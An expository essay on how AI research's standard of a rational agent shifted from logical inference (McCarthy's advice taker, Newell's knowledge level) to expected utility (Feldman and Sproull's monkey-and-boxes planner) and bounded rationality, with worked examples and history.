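# From logical reasoning to expected utility to bounded rationality: changing standards for a rational artificial agent

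## What it means to call an agent rational

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a delivery robot, a thermostat or a person. Researchers have usually wanted their agents to be rational, but they have meant different things by the word. For some, a rational agent acts on what it can infer about its goals. For others, it maximises a quantity called expected utility, finds an option that is good enough, or does as well as its limited computing power allows. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveyed the field and found no unified definition. AI researchers have often adapted their definitions from economics, philosophy and psychology, where the word has different meanings.

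*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes an agent by a function that takes everything the agent has perceived so far and returns an action, which may be to do nothing yet. The agent's program is the code that produces those actions on a particular machine. The definition does not require the agent to think, so it covers both a planner that reasons for an hour and a simple reflex that responds immediately. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about.

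### The logical sense and the economic sense

Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, starts with everyday accusations of irrationality. People call someone irrational for asserting both a claim and its opposite, or for accepting p and that p implies q but refusing to accept q. These criticisms rely on the logical sense of rationality, in which a rational thinker holds consistent beliefs and draws only conclusions that follow from them. People also call it irrational to keep buying state lottery tickets in order to get rich, since doing so for long enough will predictably make the buyer poorer. This criticism relies on the economic sense, in which a rational agent chooses well among its available alternatives, judged by its own preferences.

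The lottery player may know the exact odds and still buy a ticket without contradicting himself. Suppose a ticket costs €2 and has a one in ten million chance of winning €10 million. It returns €1 on average, but buying it breaks no rule of logic. (Doyle adds in a footnote that the economic standard may also allow the purchase if the player is also paying for the fun.) Conversely, a traveller who copies a better-informed companion with the same tastes may choose very well with almost no inference.

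Under the standard of logical rationality, an agent takes an action because its knowledge implies that the action will achieve a goal. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, proposed a principle of this kind in 1980 and remarked that it contains no notion of a best action.

The logical and economic senses of rationality overlap. The economic theory usually attaches probabilities to beliefs, and the rules of probability forbid certainty in both a claim and its opposite, so a contradiction is a fault by either standard. The two standards differ on unsound inference. A rough guess that does not strictly follow from the evidence fails the logical standard, but it can be a good choice by the economic one if a proper derivation would take a week.

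### Preference, utility and probability

A goal only divides outcomes into those that achieve it and those that don't. If the goal is to reach the airport by noon, and the bus and the taxi would both arrive in time, the goal gives no reason to choose one over the other. If both would be late, it gives no reason to prefer being ten minutes late to being three hours late. An agent with preferences can make these distinctions because it compares outcomes with one another.

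On the economic account, a choice is rational when the agent prefers no alternative to it. Several choices may pass this test, but none will if the preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. When preferences are orderly enough, a utility function can represent them by assigning higher numbers to preferred outcomes, and choosing by preference then amounts to choosing the highest number. The agent need not do any arithmetic for its choice to count as rational. Doyle compares a fixed rule that always gives the same answer to a stopped clock, which is right twice a day. The rule yields a rational choice whenever its answer happens to be the most preferred one.

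The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean the amount of pleasure minus the amount of pain. Economists kept the idea of maximising utility but stopped treating it as a measure of pleasure, because explaining everyday actions by pleasures and pains forced them to suppose some rather odd ones.

Most actions have uncertain results, so the agent also needs probabilities. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an outcome is, and the probabilities of all the possible outcomes of one action add up to 1. Here they stand for the agent's own beliefs. A rational agent can therefore be mistaken about the world, so long as it chooses well given what it believes. The expected utility of an action A is the utility of each possible outcome S, multiplied by its probability and added up:

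$$EU(A) = \sum_S p_A(S)\,U(S)$$

Doyle's example has two possible outcomes, with utilities 5 and 7 and probabilities 0.1 and 0.9:

$$EU(A) = 0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 7 = 0.5 + 6.3 = 6.8$$

Suppose the agent could instead take an action B that is certain to lead to an outcome with utility 6.5. An agent that maximises expected utility would still choose A, because its expected utility is 6.8. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, also lists a cautious rule, under which the agent assumes that the worst will happen and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. An agent following that rule would disregard the probabilities and choose B, because 6.5 is better than A's worst outcome, which has utility 5. The expected-utility rule is nonetheless the usual one. AI researchers say that an agent has perfect rationality if it always follows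 this rule, given the information it has received and with no allowance for the time needed to work out the answer.

The comparison of A with B also shows why ranking outcomes is not enough when probabilities are involved. An ordinal utility function only ranks outcomes, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. Its numbers are like places in a queue arranged by height, where the tenth smallest person is not twice as tall as the fifth smallest. A cardinal utility function also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. Its zero point and unit are still arbitrary, as in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, so one may multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant to each. The two kinds of relabelling affect the choice between A and B as follows.

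| Utilities | A's worse outcome | B's sure outcome | A's better outcome | Expected utility of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6.5 | 7 | 6.8 | A |
| Doubled, plus 3 | 13 | 16 | 17 | 16.6 | A |
| Same order, different gaps | 0 | 9.5 | 10 | 9 | B |

The last row keeps the original ranking of the three outcomes but reverses the decision. The economists John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen introduced the terms "ordinal" and "cardinal" for this distinction in 1934, according to Fishburn's *Utility Theory and Decision Theory* (2018).

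The formula averages utilities, not the quantities that determine them. In a population of tall adults and short children, a bicycle sized for the average rider fits hardly anyone. Similarly, a program with a good average running time may have poor expected utility if its rare slow runs are disastrous.

### Norm, description and design

People can use a standard of rationality to judge choices, to describe how people actually choose, or to guide the design of a system. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Gregory Wheeler explains the difference with arithmetic. Peano's axioms, the standard assumptions from which mathematicians derive facts about whole numbers, set the norm for a correct sum, but they do not describe how a child adds. They are also unsuitable for teaching a seven-year-old, because a good lesson depends on what the pupil can manage, even though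 the right answers are the same for everybody. The designer of an artificial agent is in much the same position as the teacher, because the machine has its own limits and a correct norm does not determine how to build it.

A standard of rationality can be used to describe how people choose, to say how they ought to choose, or to design a machine, and evidence against one use may not count against the others. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) reviewed field studies of who buys flood insurance and experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose subjects gave far too little weight to prior knowledge in some settings and barely responded to new evidence in others. He concluded that expected utility is not even a good approximation to what people do. The usual defence, that people behave as if they had done the calculation, also fails, because their choices differ from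 those the calculation would give. This is strong evidence against expected utility as a description, but it does not show that people ought to choose differently. Even if they ought to maximise expected utility, a designer may do better to build a machine that does not use the formula. Doyle expected AI researchers to prefer procedures that arrive at rational choices without calculating and comparing the alternatives, because such procedures should need less computation.

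Decision theory, the theory of choice built on probability and utility, requires less of an agent than the word "rational" may suggest. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, call it a minimal account that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. A person can pursue a ruinous aim and still be rational in this sense.

The descriptive question applies to machines as well as people. A computer's lack of emotion does not guarantee that it is rational. According to the entry on rationality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it takes testing to find out whether an AI system's outputs contradict one another, or whether the options it proposes maximise expected utility.

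### The designer's utility and the agent's

It is fairly clear whose preferences a utility function is meant to capture when the agent is a person, but less clear when it is a machine. Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent. It scores whole histories of the environment and defines the problem the designer has to solve. Some designs may contain an explicit copy of the function, but they don't have to.

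An agent can do well or badly by its owner's utility function without representing that function. For example, the owner of a letter-sorting machine wants letters in the right bins, with few rejects and no jams, and can score any day's work by those criteria. The machine may contain only a procedure that turns an image of a postcode into a bin number.

When a designer builds preferences into an agent, they can differ from the designer's own. The designer may make a mistake, or the code may distort what the designer meant. Sometimes the difference is deliberate, as when one person builds several agents to compete with one another. An agent may also revise its preferences based on experience. Doyle, who lists these cases, adds that users care about patience and convenience, while designers care about whether the product sells and is easy to maintain.

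Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi find a similar gap in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They argue that when such a model looks irrational, it is still meeting the objective its developers trained it on, but people are judging it by a different measure. They also want developers to bring that objective into line with what users need, since a user who wanted sound advice still has not received any.

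### The order of events

Bounded rationality is the general name for accounts of good choice by agents with limited information, time and computing power. The dates do not fit the common story that utility maximisation came first and that researchers moved on to bounded rationality after noticing the limits of computation.

- 1944–1947: von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, derive the maximising of expected utility from conditions on preferences. The idea itself goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738.
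- 1947–1956: Simon publishes *Administrative Behavior*, a study of how organisations decide, and then two papers on choosers who search until they find a good enough option.
- 1958: John McCarthy proposes a program that acts on what it deduces, at a conference in Teddington, England. The paper is in print as McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*.
- 1980: Newell restates the logical standard in an address to AI researchers.
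- 1970s–1990s: Expected utility spreads through AI. Sproull and Feldman use it to select strategies in 1977, after isolated earlier work by I. J. Good on chess (1962) and by Gorry on diagnosis (1968). By 1992 Doyle has a growing literature to survey.
- 1987–1995: Eric Horvitz uses the term "bounded optimality" in 1987 for making the best use of limited reasoning resources, and Russell and Subramanian turn the idea into a formal property of programs in 1995.

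Simon's account of limited choice was thus in place before AI had a standard of rationality to revise. Doyle credits the phrase "bounded rationality" to Simon's 1955 paper, but that paper does not contain it, and it first appeared in 1957 in Simon's collection *Models of Man*, according to the introduction to a reprint from Competition Policy International. Simon in 1947 and Good in 1952 drew early attention to the effort that deciding takes but kept expected utility as the norm, according to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

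In AI, the stated standard of rationality was logical well into the 1980s. Russell and Subramanian give the founding role to McCarthy and Newell's logical definition in their historical section, which is more exact than their abstract, where they write that the field had relied on perfect rationality "since its inception". Newell cited von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory in his address but declined to build on it. Revisions to account for limited computing came almost as soon as expected utility gained ground. Horvitz's term came five years before Doyle's paper calling for economic rationality, and much of that paper is about the limits that keep real agents from meeting the standard.

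How much of early AI counts as bounded rationality is debatable. Simon included his own work with Newell on problem solving, in which rules of thumb guide a search that ends at a satisfactory solution. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi write that the concept has largely remained separate from AI. These claims are probably about different things, since the early programs did settle for good enough solutions, but AI researchers seldom mentioned this in their definitions of rationality.

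Economics did not move promptly from maximisation to bounded rationality either. Simon recalled that in the late 1950s one might reasonably have predicted that bounded rationality would soon have a large place in mainstream economics. Instead, economists extended the theory of maximisation to the costs of searching for a good price (George Stigler, 1961) and to people's expectations about the future (John Muth, 1961). Theories of bounded rationality played only a minor part in economic research for the next two decades.

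## Acting on what one can infer: the logical standard of early AI

The logical standard has a much older model in philosophy, the practical syllogism. An ordinary syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, as when we infer that Socrates is mortal because all men are mortal and Socrates is a man. In a practical syllogism, the conclusion is an action. In chapter 7 of *De Motu Animalium*, Aristotle imagines someone who thinks that every man ought to walk and that he is a man, and who walks at once unless something prevents him. Some premises concern what is good and others what is possible. One can also reason back from a goal to a first step. A man who needs a covering, and knows that a coat is one, sets out to make a coat. If he needs B before he can have the coat, and A before B, he starts by getting A.

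Aristotle used the pattern to explain how animals come to move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), his theory covers every animal that can move itself, including insects. It explains what sets a body in motion, not whether the movement was a good choice. Aristotle comes closer to a standard of good choice when he discusses deliberation in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A doctor, for example, takes healing as his end without deliberating about it. He looks for a means to that end, then for a means to that means, until he reaches something he can do now. If several means would work, he asks which is easiest and best.

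The logical standard of early AI kept the chain of reasoning from a goal back to a first step, but left out the comparison of different ways to reach the goal. As Russell and Subramanian put it, an agent should act once it believes that some action is certain to achieve a goal.

### The advice taker

In 1958 McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker, which he had not yet started writing. It would store facts as sentences in a formal language, deduce further sentences from them, and carry out any command it deduced. Earlier programs such as the Logic Theorist also worked on formal sentences, but their rules of thumb for finding a proof were written into the program code. McCarthy wanted to write those rules as sentences too, so that a user could improve the program just by telling it things.

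In his example, a person is sitting at a desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The program has these facts: I am at the desk, the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are in the county. One can walk around the home and drive around the county. The goal is one more sentence, `want(at(I, airport))`. The program also has seven rules, paraphrased here under names that McCarthy did not use:

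- **Containment:** if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z.
- **Walking:** if two spots are in the same walkable place and I am at one of them, I can walk to the other.
- **Driving:** if two places are in the same drivable area, the car is at one of them and I am at the car, I can drive to the other.
- **Arrival:** if I have gone from x to y, I am at y.
- **Achievement:** if I can do an action in some situation, and doing it brings about a result, then the action achieves that result from that situation.
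- **Chaining:** if one action achieves a situation from which another action achieves a result, then doing both in order achieves the result.
- **Action:** if a plan achieves something I want from the situation I am in, do the first step of the plan.

The deduction then takes eight lines.

| Line | Deduced sentence | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If I am at the desk, I can walk to the car. | Walking rule: desk and car are both at home |
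| 2 | If I am at the car, I can drive from home to the airport. | Driving rule: the car is at home, and home and airport are in the county |
| 3 | If I have walked from the desk to the car, I am at the car. | Arrival rule |
| 4 | If I have driven from home to the airport, I am at the airport. | Arrival rule |
| 5 | From the desk, walking to the car achieves being at the car. | Achievement rule, lines 1 and 3 |
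| 6 | From the car, driving achieves being at the airport. | Achievement rule, lines 2 and 4 |
| 7 | From the desk, walking to the car and then driving achieves being at the airport. | Chaining rule, lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Walk from the desk to the car. | Action rule: line 7, my being at the desk, and my wanting to be at the airport |

Lines 1 to 7 are statements. Line 8, `do(go(desk, car, walking))` in McCarthy's notation, is a command, and deducing it makes the program act. This is a practical syllogism in which the want is the premise about the good and line 7 is the premise about the possible. *Is There Anything Logically Distinctive About Practical Syllogisms?* says the conclusion can be either an action or a proposition that one should do something, immediately followed by the action. McCarthy's example has the second form.

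McCarthy's action rule applies to a plan with a first step and a remainder, so it does not cover the drive itself, which is the only step left once the traveller reaches the car. McCarthy noted that a single action would have to count as a one-step plan and left the details for later.

At the Teddington conference, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the proposal belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" (*Discussion of the Paper*). He attacked the containment rule on the grounds that if "at" means "near", the rule puts everything near everything else. McCarthy answered that by "at" he meant the relation between a place and a part of it. The dispute matters little, since none of the eight lines depends on the containment rule.

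Bar-Hillel's question about relevance was more serious. A machine that knows millions of facts has to pick out the few that bear on getting to the airport before it can start deducing. McCarthy sketched an answer in which the program would file facts under headings and look first under the exact goal, then under the general goal of being somewhere, and then under wanting anything at all. He agreed that the program's intelligence, if it had any, would lie in choosing the premises, and he left the full treatment for another paper.

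Bar-Hillel also pointed out that a taxi might be cheaper, or that the traveller might cancel the flight, and he denied that the command to walk to the car could seriously follow from the premises. He was formally wrong, because the command follows from the action rule. But the rule is a poor one, since it produces a command to take the first step of *every* plan that achieves something wanted. If one adds facts about taxis, the program will deduce a command to phone for one. It will still deduce the command to walk to the car, because in ordinary logic new premises never cancel an old conclusion, and it will have no reason to prefer either command.

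McCarthy replied that he had oversimplified on purpose. He expected the conceptual difficulties to show up even in a model this simple, and thought that solving them there would make it easy to add complexity.

### Why representation came before efficiency

McCarthy's long-term aim was a program that learns from experience as well as people do. He argued that a program can learn only what it could also be told. He was sceptical of making random changes to a program's code and keeping the ones that help, because a small and interesting change in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in the code. But giving the program a new sentence can change its behaviour a great deal, and the person who adds the sentence need not know how the program works inside.

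McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, turned this priority into a division of the field. The epistemological part of intelligence is a representation of the world from which the solutions to problems follow, and the heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solutions and decides what to do. They thought most earlier work had been on the heuristic part and devoted their paper to the epistemological part. Their proposed reasoning program looks for a strategy it can prove will solve its problem, and carries it out if it finds one. To set the search aside, they also described a "Missouri program", named after the state whose motto they gave as "Show me". A person supplies the proof, and the program only checks each step and then acts.

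McCarthy and Hayes called a representation epistemologically adequate if someone can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. A description of the world as particles and forces may be true, but nobody can use it to record that John is at home. It makes sense to settle whether a representation is adequate first, because a program cannot prove that a plan will work if its stored facts do not imply it, however much it computes.

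The division is not entirely clean, however. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) recalls a puzzle about whether dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover a chessboard with two opposite corner squares removed. A program that represents the problem as all the ways of laying dominoes has too many arrangements to search. A program that counts colours can quickly show that the task is impossible, because the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino covers one of each. Both representations imply this answer, but only the second lets a program find it in reasonable time. A designer who considers only whether the facts imply the answer would miss this difference.

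Adding complexity also proved harder than McCarthy had hoped. Bar-Hillel had complained that the airport example ignores time, and McCarthy and Hayes dealt with this by attaching facts to situations. The program then had to prove that facts true in one situation were still true in the next. To show that one person could telephone another, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. This is the frame problem. With *m* changeable facts and *n* actions, a programmer might have to write *mn* statements about what does not change, which is 10,000 statements for 200 facts and 50 actions.

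The heuristic part was also difficult. In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a uniform proof method well suited to machines, and many researchers hoped it would serve as a general reasoning engine. Within about five years, according to Newell, they saw that it was too weak to prove hard theorems or plan a robot's actions. Russell and Subramanian still think McCarthy was probably right to put capability in principle first in the early days. But they doubt that AI would have pursued calculative rationality, which requires only that a program eventually reach the right answer, if researchers had known how many problems are intractable.

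### Newell's knowledge level

Newell gave the standard its most general form, which does not require the agent to reason in logic. Engineers can describe the same computer as electrical circuits, logic gates or a program that manipulates symbols, and can usually work at one level while ignoring the others. Newell proposed another level above the program, the knowledge level, at which an observer describes the system only by its possible actions, its goals and what it knows about the world. People describe a friend this way when they are puzzled that the friend has not arrived at a restaurant despite knowing where it is and promising to come.

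The law of behaviour at this level is the principle of rationality. If an agent knows that "one of its actions will lead to one of its goals", it "will select that action". Russell and Subramanian's paraphrase uses "should" instead of "will". Newell was offering a way to predict agents from outside, but the principle can also serve as a norm or as a specification for a designer.

Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle. A single action therefore cannot easily refute the principle. If the friend never turns up, the observer can decide that she forgot the address or did not want to come. The principle can predict behaviour only if the observer specifies the agent's knowledge and goals beforehand. Newell thought this was often possible, because the observer can see much of the agent's environment and because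 goals are fairly stable.

On Newell's account, an agent that knows some sentences also knows everything that follows from them. Taken literally, this is false of people, since anyone who had learned the rules of chess would know how a perfect game ends. Newell accepted such counterexamples and called the knowledge level an approximation. The approximation works well for predicting that a man will find his own bedroom, but badly for predicting whether he will remember a telephone number he has just looked up. To explain such failures, one has to examine the underlying program and see which inferences it actually makes.

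Newell also disagreed with McCarthy about the role of logic. He regarded it as the right tool for working out what an agent knows, but as only one of many ways for the agent to store its knowledge. When he once said this to McCarthy in public, McCarthy flatly denied it.

### What the auxiliary principles settle

In Newell's usage, to select an action is to put it on a list of candidates, and the agent then takes one action from the list. The main principle does not cover the case where several actions lead to the same goal, so he added the "equipotence of acceptable actions", under which the agent selects them all. For an agent with two goals, he added a preference for satisfying both. If S(G₁) and S(G₂) are the sets of actions selected for each goal, the candidates are the actions in both sets:

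$$S(G_1) \cap S(G_2)$$

Suppose a traveller can reach the airport in time by bus, taxi or car. By equipotence, all three are candidates. If she also wants to post a letter, and only the bus and the car pass a postbox, the joint principle rules out the taxi. If she also wants to avoid paying for parking, only the bus is left. The principles determine her choice without any information about how much she cares about each goal.

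But if she wants to bring her heavy suitcase and only the taxi can take it, no action is left. Newell saw that one could add more principles. An agent might have preferences among its goals, and where outcomes are uncertain it might calculate expected values or minimise its largest possible loss. He acknowledged that game theory and decision theory had already explored such principles, but he did not believe that this led to a principle that always determines the action ("No such principle exists").

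He argued the point using Frank Stockton's short story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king discovers that his daughter has a lover and sends the man into an arena with two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger that will kill him, and behind the other is a lady he must marry. The princess has found out which door is which, and she knows that the lady is her rival. She nods towards one door, and he opens it without hesitation. The story ends before the reader learns what was behind it.

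The princess knows everything relevant. She wants her lover to live and she wants her rival not to have him, but neither door gives her both. Even a complete account of her knowledge and goals does not reveal which door she nodded toward. Newell attributed this to her dilemma rather than to a defect in the theory, because there may be no higher principle that reconciles a person's conflicting goals. He called the knowledge level "radically incomplete", meaning that whole ranges of behaviour may have no explanation in terms of what the agent knows and wants.

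### Newell's objection to utility functions

A utility function would break the princess's deadlock by ranking the two outcomes. In a footnote, Newell conceded that systems with utility functions can appear to do what he had called impossible. He objected that they do it by assuming a complete set of preferences, which already determines what the agent selects in every combination of circumstances. The agent then no longer acts from knowledge of how to reach a goal, and Newell thought this abandoned the whole enterprise.

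Newell's complaint is too strong as an account of how expected utility works. Suppose the princess gives utility 3 to her lover marrying the rival and 1 to his death, and is 90% sure that the lady is behind the left door. The expected utility of nodding left is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and that of nodding right is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so she nods left. If she learns that she had the doors the wrong way round, she nods right, although her utilities have not changed. Her utilities rank the outcomes, but she still needs knowledge of the arena to connect each nod with an outcome. The complaint applies only to a function that scores the nods directly.

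Newell has a stronger argument about where the utilities come from. Expected utility determines the princess's choice because it requires an input that Newell's theory does without, the relative importance of her goals. With different utilities, the same formula would have her send the man to the tiger. An observer who learns that she prefers a living lover only by watching her nod has not predicted the nod. Utilities inferred from some of her choices may predict others, but only if her preferences are stable and orderly enough.

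His argument is therefore a reasonable warning about describing people, who may have no settled ranking of outcomes until they are forced to choose. It has much less weight for building a machine, because the designer can decide the ranking and has to make sure the machine acts sensibly when its goals conflict.

### Two routes, conflicting goals and uncertain outcomes

Under equipotence, a free lift and a €300 limousine are equally acceptable ways of getting to the airport. To fix this, Newell gave the agent general goals, such as minimising cost or effort. Unlike reaching the airport, minimising cost can be judged only by comparing the alternatives. Such goals therefore bring back the comparison between means that Aristotle's doctor makes, which the main principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

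The joint principle fails when no action satisfies all of the agent's goals. Having the agent satisfy as many goals as possible doesn't solve the problem, because it would then miss a flight to post a letter and avoid a parking fee. A list of goals doesn't specify which matter most. And because goals are all-or-nothing, the agent cannot weigh a slight delay on one errand against complete failure on another.

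Uncertainty affects almost every action outside a game or a mathematical proof. McCarthy and Hayes considered a person who looks up a friend's number and dials it. The page may be missing, the entry may be wrong, the telephone system may be down, or the friend may have fallen ill. A programmer can add a condition to exclude each of these failures, but can always think of another. An agent that acts only when its knowledge guarantees success will therefore never make the call.

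They proposed to let the program reason about what *normally* happens. If dialling normally leads to a conversation, and the program has no information to the contrary, it may conclude that dialling will *probably* lead to one. They warned that the idea was very tentative. One of their rules has a serious weakness, because it lets the program conclude that something is probably true whenever it follows from premises that are each probably true. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must work, and each independently has a 90% chance of working. Each step will probably work, so by this rule the whole plan probably will. Its actual chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

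Numerical probabilities would have exposed the error. McCarthy and Hayes accepted that a program would eventually need to make statements about the probabilities of events, but they refused to attach a number to every sentence. They did not see how to assign numbers to sentences about "all" or "some" things that matched how strongly people believe them, and they pointed out that the information needed to set the numbers is usually missing. This is a fair objection to a program that needs exact figures to act, but rough figures are enough for many choices. If a taxi is almost certain to reach the airport in time and a bus is only slightly more likely than not to do so, a traveller who cares only about arriving in time should take the taxi, whatever the exact probabilities are. Newell's principle does not favour the taxi, because it selects neither option if arriving in time must be certain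 and both if it need only be probable.

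## Why AI researchers turned to expected utility

The expected-utility rule can use the rough probabilities that make the taxi a better choice than the bus. The rule was well known outside AI by the 1950s, and AI and decision theory both draw on the work of John von Neumann, who helped develop the computer and the theory of expected utility. But AI researchers soon set their field apart by working with symbols instead of numbers, as Henrion, Breese and Horvitz recount in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991). The few early exceptions came from work on chess, medical diagnosis and planning.

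### Chess and diagnosis

A chess program can seldom follow a position to the end of the game, so it cannot prove that a move wins. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, wrote that such a machine would need "something of the nature of judgement", and that its solutions would range in quality from the best down to the worst instead of being simply right or wrong. Programmers dealt with this by giving each position a numerical score and steering towards high scores, which amounts to a makeshift utility function. Doyle thought that most work on such rules of thumb was at best implicitly about rational choice, but he made an exception for I. J. Good's paper on chess. (He dates it to 1962, but the volume that contains it, *Machine Intelligence 2*, came out in 1968.)

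Diagnosis needs probabilities because symptoms rarely prove that a patient has a particular disease. Gorry and Octo Barnett's 1968 program for heart disease used Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence given a diagnosis into the probability of the diagnosis given the evidence:

$$P(D \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid D)\,P(D)}{\sum_{D'} P(E \mid D')\,P(D')}$$

Here P(D) is the prior probability of diagnosis D, before anyone has seen the evidence E, and the sum runs over all possible diagnoses.

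The rule is short, but it needs a great many numbers. A patient may have any combination of *n* diseases, so there are 2ⁿ possible diagnoses, and someone has to estimate how likely every combination of findings is under each. With ten diseases and ten findings, that makes 1,048,575 separate numbers. The early builders therefore assumed that each patient has exactly one of the diseases and that, given the disease, the presence of one finding does not affect the probability of another. The same problem then needs only 109 numbers, 100 for how often each disease produces each finding and nine for how common the diseases are. (The tenth follows from the other nine, because they add up to 1.)

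Real patients often violate both assumptions, but the programs worked surprisingly well. Henrion and colleagues report that a program by F. T. de Dombal's group averaged over 90% accuracy in diagnosing acute abdominal pain, while expert physicians averaged between 65% and 80%. Enthusiasm still faded in the early 1970s. Many of the programs were awkward to use, and their builders had paid little attention to how doctors worked. Critics also attacked the two assumptions, and the method became known as "Idiot's Bayes". Some researchers, including Gorry himself, came to doubt that decision theory could handle the rich structure of human knowledge.

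### The hungry monkey

Interest in using expected utility for planning grew out of problems with a robot. In 1970, researchers at Stanford built a system with a camera and a mechanical arm to solve Instant Insanity, a puzzle in which the player stacks four blocks so that every side of the tower shows four colours. Sproull (1977), in *Strategy Construction using a Synthesis of Heuristic and Decision-Theoretic Methods*, recalls questions about how long the vision program should keep looking for edges, and whether to use a different block when the arm would otherwise have to put one down and grasp it again, which was slow and unreliable. The system had no way to compare one sequence of actions with another.

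Feldman and Sproull (1977) used a standard AI exercise to develop a remedy in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*. A hungry monkey is in a room where bananas hang out of reach. It can eat them if it walks to a box, pushes the box under them and climbs up. A symbolic planner finds this sequence by checking what each step requires and what it changes. Pushing the box, for instance, requires the monkey to be beside it and changes the positions of both.

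If the room contains four boxes, the planner can produce four plans that achieve the goal. Newell's principle would select them all. Feldman and Sproull instead gave eating a value of 200 and subtracted 1 for each unit of distance walked, 10 for each unit of pushing, 20 for climbing, and 5 for the act of eating. Not trying has a utility of 0.

They then added the risk that a box is cardboard rather than wooden and collapses when the monkey climbs on it. If each box has a 0.8 chance of being wooden, the figures are as follows.

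| Box | Walk | Push | Climb | Eat | Value of eating | Utility if the box holds | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −117 | −20 | −5 | 200 | 55 | 16 |
| B | −13 | −36 | −20 | −5 | 200 | 126 | 87 |
| C | −6 | −64 | −20 | −5 | 200 | 105 | 66 |
| D | −13 | −81 | −20 | −5 | 200 | 81 | 42 |

The monkey pays for walking, pushing and climbing whether or not the box holds. It gets the food, worth 195 after the cost of eating, only if it does. For box B and a probability *p* that the box is wooden, the expected utility is therefore

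$$EU(B) = -69 + 195p$$

With *p* = 0.8 this gives −69 + 156 = 87, as in the table. Box B is the best choice even though A and C are closer to the monkey, because pushing reduces utility so much more per unit than walking does. If pushing reduced it no more per unit than walking, C would be the best choice.

The monkey may trust some boxes more than others. Using C lowers utility by 90 before the meal, 21 more than using B, so C is the better choice only if its chance of being wooden exceeds B's by more than 21/195, or about 0.108, which Feldman and Sproull round to 0.11. If B's chance is 0.8, C's must be above about 0.91.

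This threshold depends on how much the food is worth. If eating were worth 100 instead of 200, C would have to be more reliable by 21/95, or about 0.22, to justify the extra pushing. When all the boxes are equally reliable, the value of the food doesn't affect which box is best, only whether to try at all.

The same arithmetic gives the value of a backup plan. If B collapses, the monkey can clear away the wreckage, which lowers its utility by 20, and try C. The expected utility of doing this is 66 − 20 = 46. (The paper prints 45.) The monkey will need the backup one time in five, so having one raises the expected utility of the plan from 87 to about 96.

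Expected utility also shows whether a test is worth making. Thumping a box lowers utility by 10 and always reveals what the box is made of. Thumping B before pushing it saves 56 in wasted pushing and climbing if the box is cardboard. The probability of cardboard is 0.2, so the test saves 0.2 × 56 = 11.2 on average, slightly more than the 10 lost by thumping, and the plan's expected utility rises from 87 to 88. Inspecting the box from across the room lowers utility by 20 and gives the right answer nine times in ten. Adding this test lowers the expected utility to 69, because of the larger loss and because the test sometimes makes the monkey reject a sound box. Decision theorists call the rise in expected utility due to a test the value of information.

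A purely symbolic planner could handle such trade-offs without utilities. It could divide distances into long and short, and store the preference that being fed after a long walk is better than being hungry after a short one. Feldman and Sproull thought such models were crude in cases where a little arithmetic would be more natural. Their better argument is that a utility function is easier to adapt when the problem changes. A program that uses rules to compare flying with driving needs new rules when someone adds trains, and it may need them for many combinations of price, speed and delay. With a utility function, the programmer describes the trains and the program evaluates them with the existing formula.

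Feldman and Sproull note that the advantage is smaller when costs are negligible or all solutions are equally good, as when a theorem-proving program needs any proof, however long. They also admit that the numbers may be hard to get. In the monkey example, someone had to decide that a meal was worth ten climbs. A high expected utility also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a monkey that chooses B and has no backup plan goes hungry one time in five.

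### Which inferences are worth making

Feldman and Sproull used utilities mainly to choose among actions. Doyle applied the same argument to thinking, because a reasoner also chooses which inferences to make. He summed up logicism, the view that logic is the theory of ideal thinking, in the rule "If it's sound, do it!" An inference is sound if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The rule gives no reason to prefer useful conclusions to useless ones. From the premise that the bus leaves at nine, a reasoner can soundly infer that it leaves before ten, but also that it leaves at nine or Paris is in Spain, and can keep adding alternatives without end.

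This does harm only when the reasoner's time is limited. A program that keeps deducing until a deadline may solve one problem and fail on another that looks the same to a person, depending on which inferences it happened to make first. A program that could estimate the value of its inferences might instead answer "I don't know" to a hopeless question and spend the time on a more promising one.

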